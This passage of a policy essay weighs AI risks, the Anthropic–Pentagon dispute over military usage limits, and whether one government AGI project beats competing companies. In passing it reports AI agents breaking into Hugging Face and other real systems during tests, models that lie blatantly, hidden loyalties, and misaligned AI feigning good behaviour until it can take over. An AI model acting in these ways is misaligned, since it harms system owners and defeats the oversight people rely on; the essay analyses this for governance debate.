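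The number of attackers matters more here than in a struggle for power. Suppose that 1,000 people want to start a pandemic and each has a 0.01% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI makes each of them ten times as likely to succeed, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 63%, though none of them would be any closer to ruling a country. These figures are also invented, but they show how a large number of weak attackers can be more dangerous than a few strong ones.

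Amodei thinks the best objection is that few of these people would try. Months of careful work would put off most disturbed loners, the disease might infect them, and they could not choose their victims. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack within a few years of that point.

There are other reasons to rank pandemics lower. Even dictatorships do not want them, so Amodei, who is usually sceptical of international cooperation on AI, sees some chance of cooperation against this threat. Vaccines, air purification and checks on DNA orders would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Survivors of a pandemic could also rebuild, with no ruler or machine in power to stop them.

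Mirror life might be an exception. Scientists warned in 2024 that someone could eventually build bacteria from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Other organisms might be unable to break these bacteria down, and in the worst case the bacteria could destroy all life on Earth. One participant in MacAskill's discussion asked whether his figure of less than 1% allowed for this. Leaving mirror life aside, there is a strong case for ranking pandemics first by deaths over the next few years, since an attacker would not need AGI, but the case is weaker for someone who cares most about irreversible harm.

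### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both changed the world. They reject the view of AI as a separate species or a highly autonomous superintelligence. They mean "normal" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

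Their prediction depends on people adopting inventions slowly. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from turning it into useful products, and both from getting people to adopt those products and change how they work. Impressive new models alone therefore do not refute the prediction. If the prediction is right, courts, employers and regulators have time to adapt, and the main dangers come from the police forces, companies and armies that decide how to use AI.

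They advise reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be ordinary. For example, MIRI's proposed ban would put advanced AI under the control of a few powerful governments. If AI is ordinary, the ban would concentrate power to prevent a takeover that was never going to happen.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, objects that gradual effects do not make a technology ordinary. Slow adoption also offers little protection from systems that a developer has not yet released. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, the pace of AI adoption at hospitals or banks made no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the break-in, including the missed alert, was an ordinary security failure.

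Their essay also does not argue for leaving AI developers alone. A law scholar notes in a Jotwell review that the essay's reasoning does not extend to laws against the harms of present AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

### What would change their minds

MIRI's supporters should worry less if researchers could look inside a new model and predict what it would do in untested situations, and if those predictions kept coming true as models became more capable. Good behaviour alone would not reassure them, because they expect a clever misaligned AI to behave well until it can win. That makes their view hard, but not impossible, to test. MIRI says today's systems are still bad at deception and cites the cases researchers have caught as a warning. If researchers kept looking hard and stopped finding such cases while models were still bad at hiding them, that should count against MIRI's view.

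Narayanan and Kapoor should worry more about AI systems themselves if one got past good safeguards run by people who responded promptly, but not merely because people missed another alert. They should also reconsider if organisations began handing long, high-stakes work to AI within months rather than decades.

For Davidson, the most useful evidence would come from models trained mostly on automated rewards. One commenter on his note asked whether Claude 3.5 would stop being nice if someone fooled it into thinking it had taken control of the world. Researchers could try this with newer models, although a capable one might detect the trick. If such models kept treating people well, his view would look stronger. If they ignored people to finish some task, he would have less reason to prefer an AI ruler, and MacAskill would have less reason to expect AI to keep people alive.

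Experiments could settle part of the dispute about pandemics by measuring how much AI helps beginners with harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. They would show much less about how many people want to start a pandemic and have the patience to try.

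## Whether a company or a government prevails when they disagree: the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

In late 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its limits on the military use of its AI. The dispute is the closest thing to a test of whether a government or an AI developer would prevail in a serious disagreement. People who see companies as the greatest danger doubt that governments can still restrain them. Others fear governments most and doubt that a company could restrain one that has advanced AI.

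### Two limits and an ultimatum

The fullest account of the events is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without a human decision.

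In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who exchanged drafts with him, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

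On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

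The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He made the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying they were "very close".

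*Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that OpenAI took Anthropic's place within hours of Trump's order. Altman promised to uphold the same safety principles, but in a leaked internal memo Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI published its own description of the safeguards in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

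If that description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused from Anthropic. The two sets of limits may still differ in practice, because the effect of a ban on mass surveillance depends on how much surveillance is judged to be "mass".

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, pending a full decision, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court, which weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

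Their later rulings also reached opposite results. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how much those results depended on the wording of the two laws.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | Appeals court, 2–1, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
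| Did the government punish Anthropic for its public criticism? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did skipping the required procedures matter? | Yes | No |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans are unlawful | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic |

The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but for now it cannot bar them from doing other business with Anthropic. Trump's order to the rest of the government remains largely blocked.

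The two courts also gave different weight to similar evidence. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on a claim that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin considered what appear to be the same two incidents. She found that the researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the operation.

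After delivering Claude, Anthropic cannot see how the military uses it, change it or switch it off. The appeals court still saw a danger, because Anthropic could train the model beforehand to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority saying that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

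This is a reasonable worry about AI, and it resembles the fear of hidden loyalties, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as saying that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

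On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had announced no decision by early December.

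### Why the Pentagon should decide

Voters can remove a government that misuses force, but not a supplier's chief executive. Altman has made a similar argument, presenting the issue as a choice between elected governments and private companies. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, argues that even a contract condition that seems harmless gives the supplier political power. If the condition forbids targeting innocent civilians, someone must decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. An army has its own lawyers and commanders for these decisions, and they answer to elected officials.

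Conditions can also be dangerous in an emergency. In a statement to the court, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in military decisions. Still, an officer who has to call a company during an attack needs its approval. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on.

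These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere, which Lin said it was free to do. They do not justify Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military, or explain why he threatened to make Anthropic supply a product he considered too risky to buy.

Michael has since described much broader limits than the two in Lin's account. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its software for managing battles or developing weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Perhaps he thinks a ban on autonomous warfare covers these uses. If so, the disagreement is a good example of Luckey's point.

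### Why a supplier may refuse

The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause would protect people only as well as the law does. Mass recording of public conversations, Amodei's example of surveillance that is probably constitutional, was of little use before AI, so Congress had little reason to forbid it. Until Congress updates the law, the clause would let the executive branch decide how far to take such surveillance without the approval of an elected legislature.

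When a company refuses to sell, the government can still find another supplier, build its own system or ask Congress for the power to compel the sale, so the refusal does not impose the company's policy on the country. Each of these options takes some effort and may attract attention, which gives other people time to object.

Anthropic's limits were weaker than the argument about vetoes suggests. They existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so the Pentagon could have broken them without the company knowing.

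A refusal built into the model would be much harder to ignore. If AI replaces the clerks and soldiers who might disobey a tyrant, an AI that refuses to draw up lists of dissidents could restore some of the protection they gave. But when one soldier refuses an order, others can still obey it, whereas a model's refusal would apply to every copy. Its developer would have decided in advance which orders the whole army could carry out. People who fear governments most have good reason to want such a model, but it should alarm those who fear companies most.

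### Wiblin's answers to the critics

Robert Wiblin, who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, answered three charges against Anthropic and its supporters in an episode he recorded on 25 March, the day before Lin's first ruling.

The investor Marc Andreessen accused the supporters of hypocrisy for opposing government control of AI after having wanted it. Wiblin, who has called for such oversight for years, answers that it also matters how the government uses its control. Someone can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when he closes them to collect bribes. This rebuts the charge against anyone who wanted safety rules. It is a weaker defense of those who argued only that elected governments should have the final say, and they should explain what limits they had in mind.

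Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, made the charge of naivety. Amodei has compared advances in AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson argued that no government would tolerate a private company with that much power, so Anthropic had to accept a subservient role or the government would try to destroy it. Wiblin replies that a powerful government's behaviour can be predictable without being acceptable. He also doubts that fear of a private company's power motivated the Pentagon. If it had, he would have expected new laws for the whole industry, but the government punished one company and offered looser terms to its competitors.

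Events since then have partly supported Thompson. He expected an early injunction, and Anthropic got one the next day. It lost in the appeals court six months later, but it has not collapsed. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic joined the stock market on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, although the company says its exclusion has cost it billions in business. But Thompson's prediction was about AI that could rival an army, and Anthropic's survival is weak evidence of what a government would do if it believed a company had such a system.

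Luckey made the third charge, that Anthropic was acting undemocratically. Wiblin answers that in a democracy people may refuse to work on projects they oppose without the state crushing them. He adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits that also bind a less scrupulous successor. His first point is a strong defence of refusing to sell, but Luckey's complaint was about a company that sells to the military with conditions. Wiblin concedes that this might be a reasonable ground for ending the contract.

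### What Americans said

Both sides claimed to defend democracy, and the public tended to favour the company's position. On 25 February, Morning Consult polled 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees.

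Support was lower when the question mentioned the military's needs. People preferred letting AI companies ban uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons over requiring them to give the military full access, by 53% to 29%. The drop was larger among Republicans (from 65% for the general statement to 43% for the specific right) than among Democrats (from 73% to 58%).

The results on the dispute itself are less useful. Most respondents (56%) had heard little or nothing about it. Of those who knew about it, 50% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35% called it necessary. ITIF's press release gives these figures as the views of all Americans, while the list of main findings gives 47% and 29%. The interviews also took place two days before Trump and Hegseth imposed penalties, so respondents were not judging the actual measures.

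In the poll, 14% of respondents said they trusted the military most with decisions about AI, and another 14% said AI companies. An independent scientific or ethical board was the most common choice, at 22%, and 25% were unsure.

### Trusting neither side

Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share that distrust. They admire Amodei's stand but call it primarily posturing, because a reputation for principle has commercial value when competing models are about equally good. They also point out that Anthropic chose to work with the Pentagon and with the surveillance company Palantir. They don't expect the Pentagon to look after the public's interests either, and think it should get as much from the weapons it buys as the law allows.

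Sanders and Schneier argue that if the public does not want AI to watch it or to kill without human control, Congress should restrict those uses and give suppliers stronger legal protection when they refuse a contract. ITIF's vice president, Daniel Castro, also wants clear limits in law, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. A law would bind every supplier and would still apply if a company's intentions changed. But someone would have to enforce it, and a company cannot report a violation if it cannot see how the military uses its AI. Inspectors inside the government would need access to records of that use and protection from the officials they inspect.

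*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives a more general account of why both sides need limits. It borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only between a state too strong for society to control and a state too weak to govern. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving officials overwhelming powers of surveillance or by making private groups so capable that the state loses its authority over them. On this view, an official who can blacklist any contractor for setting conditions moves the country towards the first danger, while a developer whose model decides which lawful orders an army can carry out moves it towards the second.

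A close alliance between a government and a developer could be worse than a victory for either. Each could supply what the other lacks, and neither would have much reason to expose the other. The public knows about the emails between Amodei and Michael because the dispute went to court. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms, few people would have heard of them.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were never far apart, as they disagreed about only two uses among many. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, and by April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. None of this shows that Anthropic or OpenAI has made a corrupt bargain. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that some of the people needed for such a bargain might resist it.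 But outsiders would find it hard to tell a corrupt bargain from ordinary secret defence work.

### If the AI were much stronger

Anthropic's refusal did little to restrain the Pentagon, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Sanders and Schneier note that users prefer the best model to the tenth best only about six times in ten, and that the Pentagon already has dozens of models it can run without any developer's permission. If one company were far ahead, its refusal would matter much more, and the government would have a stronger reason to take control of it. A government might start by using the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do. He never did, so no court has ruled on whether he could.

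The dispute is also weak evidence about whether a government could stop a reckless developer. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow more uses of its AI, and never tried to stop the company from training or releasing a model. Losing government contracts would not necessarily deter a company with many other customers, especially one that expected its next model to make it far more powerful.

The courts were a stronger check than either side was on the other. Lin stopped the broadest measures within a month, which may have saved much of Anthropic's business, but the case was still undecided after nine months. That pace is fast enough for a contract dispute, but if AI began to improve itself rapidly, one side might gain a decisive advantage before the courts ruled.

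Judges may also be least willing to intervene when the danger is greatest. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly because the country was at war. A government that believed it was in a race for superintelligence could give a similar reason for overriding a developer, and such a race, unlike a war, might have no clear end.

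## Whether one government-led project would be safer than several competing companies

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the Pentagon had other suppliers and Anthropic had other customers. A single government-led project would remove both alternatives. People who most fear competition see such a project as a way to end the race between American companies. People who most fear governments or human takeover object that it would put the strongest AI under one authority, with no equal to check it. Those who fear AI systems themselves could support or oppose it, because one project would be easier to pause than six, but if its AI escaped control, nobody else would have anything strong enough to contain it.

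### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single government-led project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that AGI would soon look so close that the US government would take charge "one way or another". The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (the scare quotes are his), and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He argued that a startup is not equipped to run the country's most important defence project, and that private companies have no hope of resisting all-out espionage without the government's help. *Against racing to AGI* quotes his claim that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", which in his view puts the free world's survival at stake.

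*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The paper also says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI developers.

Others want public ownership because they think governments have more legitimacy than companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. Congress would oversee the research, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres. The people running the models would be accountable to the public rather than to shareholders, and the companies would stop duplicating each other's expensive training. But Schneier and Sanders consider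 AGI a fanciful goal and want the laboratories to build useful tools instead, so they are not defending Aschenbrenner's project. Investors seem unlikely to abandon Anthropic after its large share sale in November.

*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), written from the left, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Ackerman's follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, complains that the industry is embedding itself in "the Security State". Nationalisation would end the oligarchs' control of AI, but it could tie AI even more closely to the security services.

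Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, which is a good reason to let governments make the rules for AI. It is a weaker reason to let a government run the only AGI project, because elections and courts restrain officials only if voters and judges can find out what the officials are doing. An American election also gives the government no mandate from people in India or Brazil, who would have to live with the results.

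### Racing at home and abroad

Davidson and Hadshar examine the question most closely in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough note. They use "centralising" to mean merging all the existing projects or closing all but the leader, and "western" to mean roughly "American".

A single project would have no domestic rival, though its own teams might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that this would improve safety much, because regulation could restrain several companies too. Competing companies also have reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research and offer customers safer products.

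A commenter on LessWrong later questioned how much customers care. The commenter said several companies had released models that lied blatantly, and people, including the commenter, used them anyway because they were more capable. One author accepted this as modest evidence against their view and had also become more worried about racing. The author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

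The same commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI that nobody can stop. If the chances are independent, the total risk is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six. But if all the projects use the same methods, they may succeed or fail together, which would keep the total risk much closer to 5%.

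One author replied that more projects would mean more chances of success, because a single good one might save the rest by sharing a way of aligning AI or producing convincing evidence that ordinary training is dangerous. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable discoveries to competitors, and thought that an aligned AI built three months before a misaligned one would offer little protection, because destroying is easier than defending. The author expected good projects to matter more for the next few years but conceded that this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. On that view, a government might be right to allow several projects now and merge them later.

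The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Merging the companies' chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work. As a hypothetical example, suppose the United States would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 42. If merging saves the United States six months and China does not react, the lead grows from six months to twelve. If China responds by centralising too and saves eight months, the lead shrinks to four and both countries reach AGI sooner.

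Davidson and Hadshar think China would probably react, and might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his co-authors also warn that such a project "risks prompting hostile countermeasures", as quoted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* (2025). A government that had centralised AI development to beat China might also find it politically hard to use its lead for a pause. The White House already says on its website that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it.

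A merged project might not be faster. In a comment on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Xavier O'Rourke argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and code, and that the best of several companies would probably make them better than one big organisation. Hadshar tentatively agreed that centralising might slow AI down. Another commenter saw this as the main argument for centralising, because a slowdown would give researchers more time to solve alignment. One co-author called that position reasonable but objected that bureaucracy also reduces competence, which safety work needs.

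### Stolen models

A thief who copies the file of numbers that makes up a trained model has the model. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, and perhaps a larger one. In one author's example, the government replaces three companies of 100 employees each with a project of 1,000, which gives spies more than three times as many people to recruit or deceive.

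Critics answered that several companies are only as secure as the weakest one. One critic illustrated this with invented numbers, starting with a 50% chance of theft from a single project. With three companies, thieves would have to divide their effort, which might reduce the chance to 33% for each, but the chance of at least one theft would rise to about 70%.

The authors accept that one project would probably be more secure than several, but they think the relevant question is whether several could be secure enough. One of them expects that the US government could protect between two and five projects against state-backed hackers. They also argue that centralising would do more to keep models away from small groups than from China, which has more skill and a stronger motive to steal them. This security benefit therefore matters more to people who rank engineered pandemics first than to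 those who mainly fear Chinese dominance.

### One authority

Davidson and Hadshar are most worried about power concentration. Without competitors, the project could sell weaker systems at high prices and keep the strongest for itself. Fewer independent experts would be able to find a hidden loyalty in its systems, although Davidson and Hadshar note that a fierce race could also give a chief executive an excuse to skip checks for one. Because there is only one president, a single project would also probably have closer ties to the White House than any of several companies would.

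Rules could limit the project, for example by requiring it to let other companies adapt and sell its models and by keeping it out of lobbying and the media. But the project would sell its products only because a policy required it, whereas a company has to sell its products to avoid bankruptcy. Davidson and Hadshar write that they have seen no plan that comes close to explaining what would stop the project from ignoring its limits once it had enormous power.

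They conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power to an extreme degree without greatly reducing the risk of AI takeover. They are very uncertain about this, but they think no one should be confident that centralising would be good.

Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%. One commenter argued that if AI takeover is likely, the number of projects hardly matters, only the quality of the first one to succeed. The authors replied that even then, centralising could be a mistake if it worsened the race with China. MIRI thinks a centralised project would help only if its purpose was to prevent superintelligence.

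Davidson and Hadshar also think that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. Good versions of both depend on a competent government, and a government that cannot regulate five companies would probably not run a single project well either.

### The ring and the wrong president

Some opponents compare a centralised project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts people who try to use it for good. They think the project would wrong people even if its leaders were kind, because everyone else would live at their mercy. They also argue that most people behave decently partly because they need others' cooperation. The leaders would lose that incentive, and their jobs would attract people who want power.

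The comparison is an argument against letting any project get far ahead, whether a government or a private company runs it. Having several projects helps only if they stay roughly level and do not collude. Davidson and Hadshar suggest keeping them level by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals full copies of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power.

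A more practical objection is that the wrong people may be in office. A commenter on their note, writing when Donald Trump was about to return to the presidency, expected him to appoint someone who would ignore the dangers. Another thought that putting his administration in charge of AGI would be even worse than having Sam Altman as "god-emperor". The objection applies to any government, though readers will distrust different leaders. A project can outlast the president who created it, so its supporters should ask whether they would still want it under the candidate they trust least.

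In October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, four officials who will coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. According to RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), the group reports to the president and his chief of staff. One member is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026) reports that the group's powers to oversee AI development remain unclear. It is far from a centralised project. If it became one, engineers who had supported Anthropic's limits on surveillance could end up working for the officials who rejected those limits, and could refuse only by resigning.

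Adam Thierer opposes government control on more general grounds in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership. This pattern is a reason to be wary of such calls, but it doesn't show whether AI's dangers are closer to those of the telephone or the atomic bomb.

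### Between nationalisation and private freedom

A full merger may be unlikely anyway. *Soft nationalization* argues that one is legally, politically and practically improbable, because the industry has more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It predicts that the US government will instead gain control gradually, through many separate policies. Davidson and Hadshar also argue that rising costs would not necessarily leave only one developer, since two could survive if revenue from AGI were more than double the cost of training it.

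The table compares some intermediate arrangements.

| Arrangement | How it works | Danger it reduces | Danger it increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Developers need approval to train much more capable models | Domestic racing, misalignment | Officials favouring friendly companies |
| Security requirements | The government sets or provides protection against theft | Misuse by terrorists and rival states | Security services gaining a foothold in companies |
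| Joint oversight | Outside evaluators work inside companies | Carelessness, hidden loyalties | False reassurance if the evaluators see too little |
| Golden share | The government can veto decisions that threaten public safety | Reckless company leaders | Political pressure on companies |
| Training-only project | One project trains the base models and several companies adapt and sell them | Domestic racing, monopoly over AI's uses | Control of all AI from a single point |
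| International project | Rival countries build AGI together | Racing between states | A global authority with no outside rival |

One commenter argued that licensing strict enough to work would amount to centralisation, because a single body would decide who could train what. An author disagreed, since several companies would still own the powerful AI they built. The author is right about ownership, but licensing would still give officials a great deal of power. For example, a president who could blacklist Anthropic for its contract terms might also deny it a licence.

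Developers have already agreed to joint oversight. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that they agreed in a White House accord to admit outside evaluators. It proposes that the evaluators also check a new promise to spend at least 75% of computing power on serving users rather than on AI that improves itself. By one estimate, the leading developers now spend less than 40% on users. The promise would be a simple way to slow the race without a new agency. But InfoCom describes the accord as self-regulation, and METR's experience at OpenAI shows that a company can decide what outside evaluators investigate.

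In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim mentions golden shares and compares public control of computing and power to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal body that took over a dam and factories Henry Ford had wanted to buy. Non-voting shares for the public, which Kim also mentions, would spread AI's profits without giving the government any control. They should appeal to people who fear markets and governments about equally, but they would not help prevent an accident or a coup.

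In the training-only version, the central project would test its models for catastrophic risks but could not sell services or lobby. More than five companies would compete to adapt its models. This is a clever way to end the race to train bigger models without creating a monopoly in everything else. But the project would still have the strongest models first, and someone would have to stop it from using them.

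The argument for an international project is in one way stronger than the argument for a national one, because a government can regulate a race between its own companies, but no authority can regulate a race between the United States and China. One author makes this point but thinks the two countries are very unlikely to agree. Members of the project could also take what they learned home to secret projects. A looser proposal, which a commenter attributes to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is for a coalition to develop several AGIs at the same pace, each on its own computers. No single AGI would then be in charge, provided that no member secretly got ahead.

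### Secrecy

Governments and companies can each run AI projects openly or in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy makes both AI takeover and human takeover more likely, whoever owns the project.

He estimated that the public typically learns of a major new AI ability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects developers to keep AGI secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash and faster competition. Only a few dozen people might then be responsible for checking whether the AI was aligned. They would get little help from outside experts, because each expert who was told could leak the secret, and the company's leaders and a few officials would decide which warnings to ignore. The AI could take over if they misjudged it, and even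 if they were right about it, the same few people would have an obedient superhuman AI that nobody else knew about.

Kokotajlo expects even a private company to tell the White House about its project, because a whistleblower might otherwise persuade the president to shut it down. A president who had already agreed that the technology must stay out of Chinese hands would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor. A secret company project could therefore end up being run by much the same small group as a secret government one.

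The Manhattan Project shows that public ownership does not guarantee public control. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, while Soviet spies kept Stalin informed. An AI project hidden from Congress in the same way would have little of the legitimacy that Schneier and Sanders want from public ownership.

Kokotajlo once favoured secrecy because he thought openness would intensify the race, and that the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first. He now thinks that rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, that China will find out, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

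He wants developers to publish what their internal systems can do and why they think those systems are safe, and to let employees criticise that reasoning in public. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models, but not copies. He expects this to put between ten and a thousand times more brainpower into safety work, and accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner.

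His point about spies is more convincing about China than about domestic competitors, which may know much less about one another's secrets. A company that announced a breakthrough could show its American rivals what was possible and make them hurry. Researchers with access to the model could also use distillation to train a competing one. Publishing safety arguments and test results avoids most of the distillation risk, so it is a better first step than giving thousands of people access.

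### What would favour each arrangement

There would be a strong reason to centralise if spies kept stealing models from companies that already had the government's full help, or if there were signs that China lacked the chips to respond. Another reason would be if companies repeatedly continued training models despite clear warnings of misalignment, because a single project could stop to investigate without falling behind a domestic rival. But all of this would favour centralising only if someone had also designed limits that the project's own leaders could not remove.

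The security failures of 2026 are mixed evidence. Agents from at least three developers broke into real systems, which suggests that more projects mean more accidents. But the failures were similar, so a single project using the same methods might have failed too. The public also learned of the largest attack quickly because Hugging Face, an independent company, announced it. A government could have classified a similar accident inside its own project.

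Several competing companies would look safer if they shared safety discoveries and exposed one another's faults, or if American steps towards a merger led China to carry out its own. The case for competing companies would also be stronger if officials used their power over AI to punish critics, though the courts disagree about whether this happened to Anthropic.

The best evidence for licensing and joint oversight would be an evaluator publishing something a developer wanted to hide, or a developer stopping a training run because an evaluator objected. 24 Chasa's *Белият дом дава 120 дни на специалисти да докладват за рисковете* reports that the Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and settle the federal government's responsibilities. If the period began with Trump's announcement, it ends around the start of February 2027. A proposal for evaluators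 who answer to Congress as well as the president would ease people's fear of both companies and governments. If they answered only to the president, companies would face more scrutiny but the White House would not.

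## How the public ranks companies and governments

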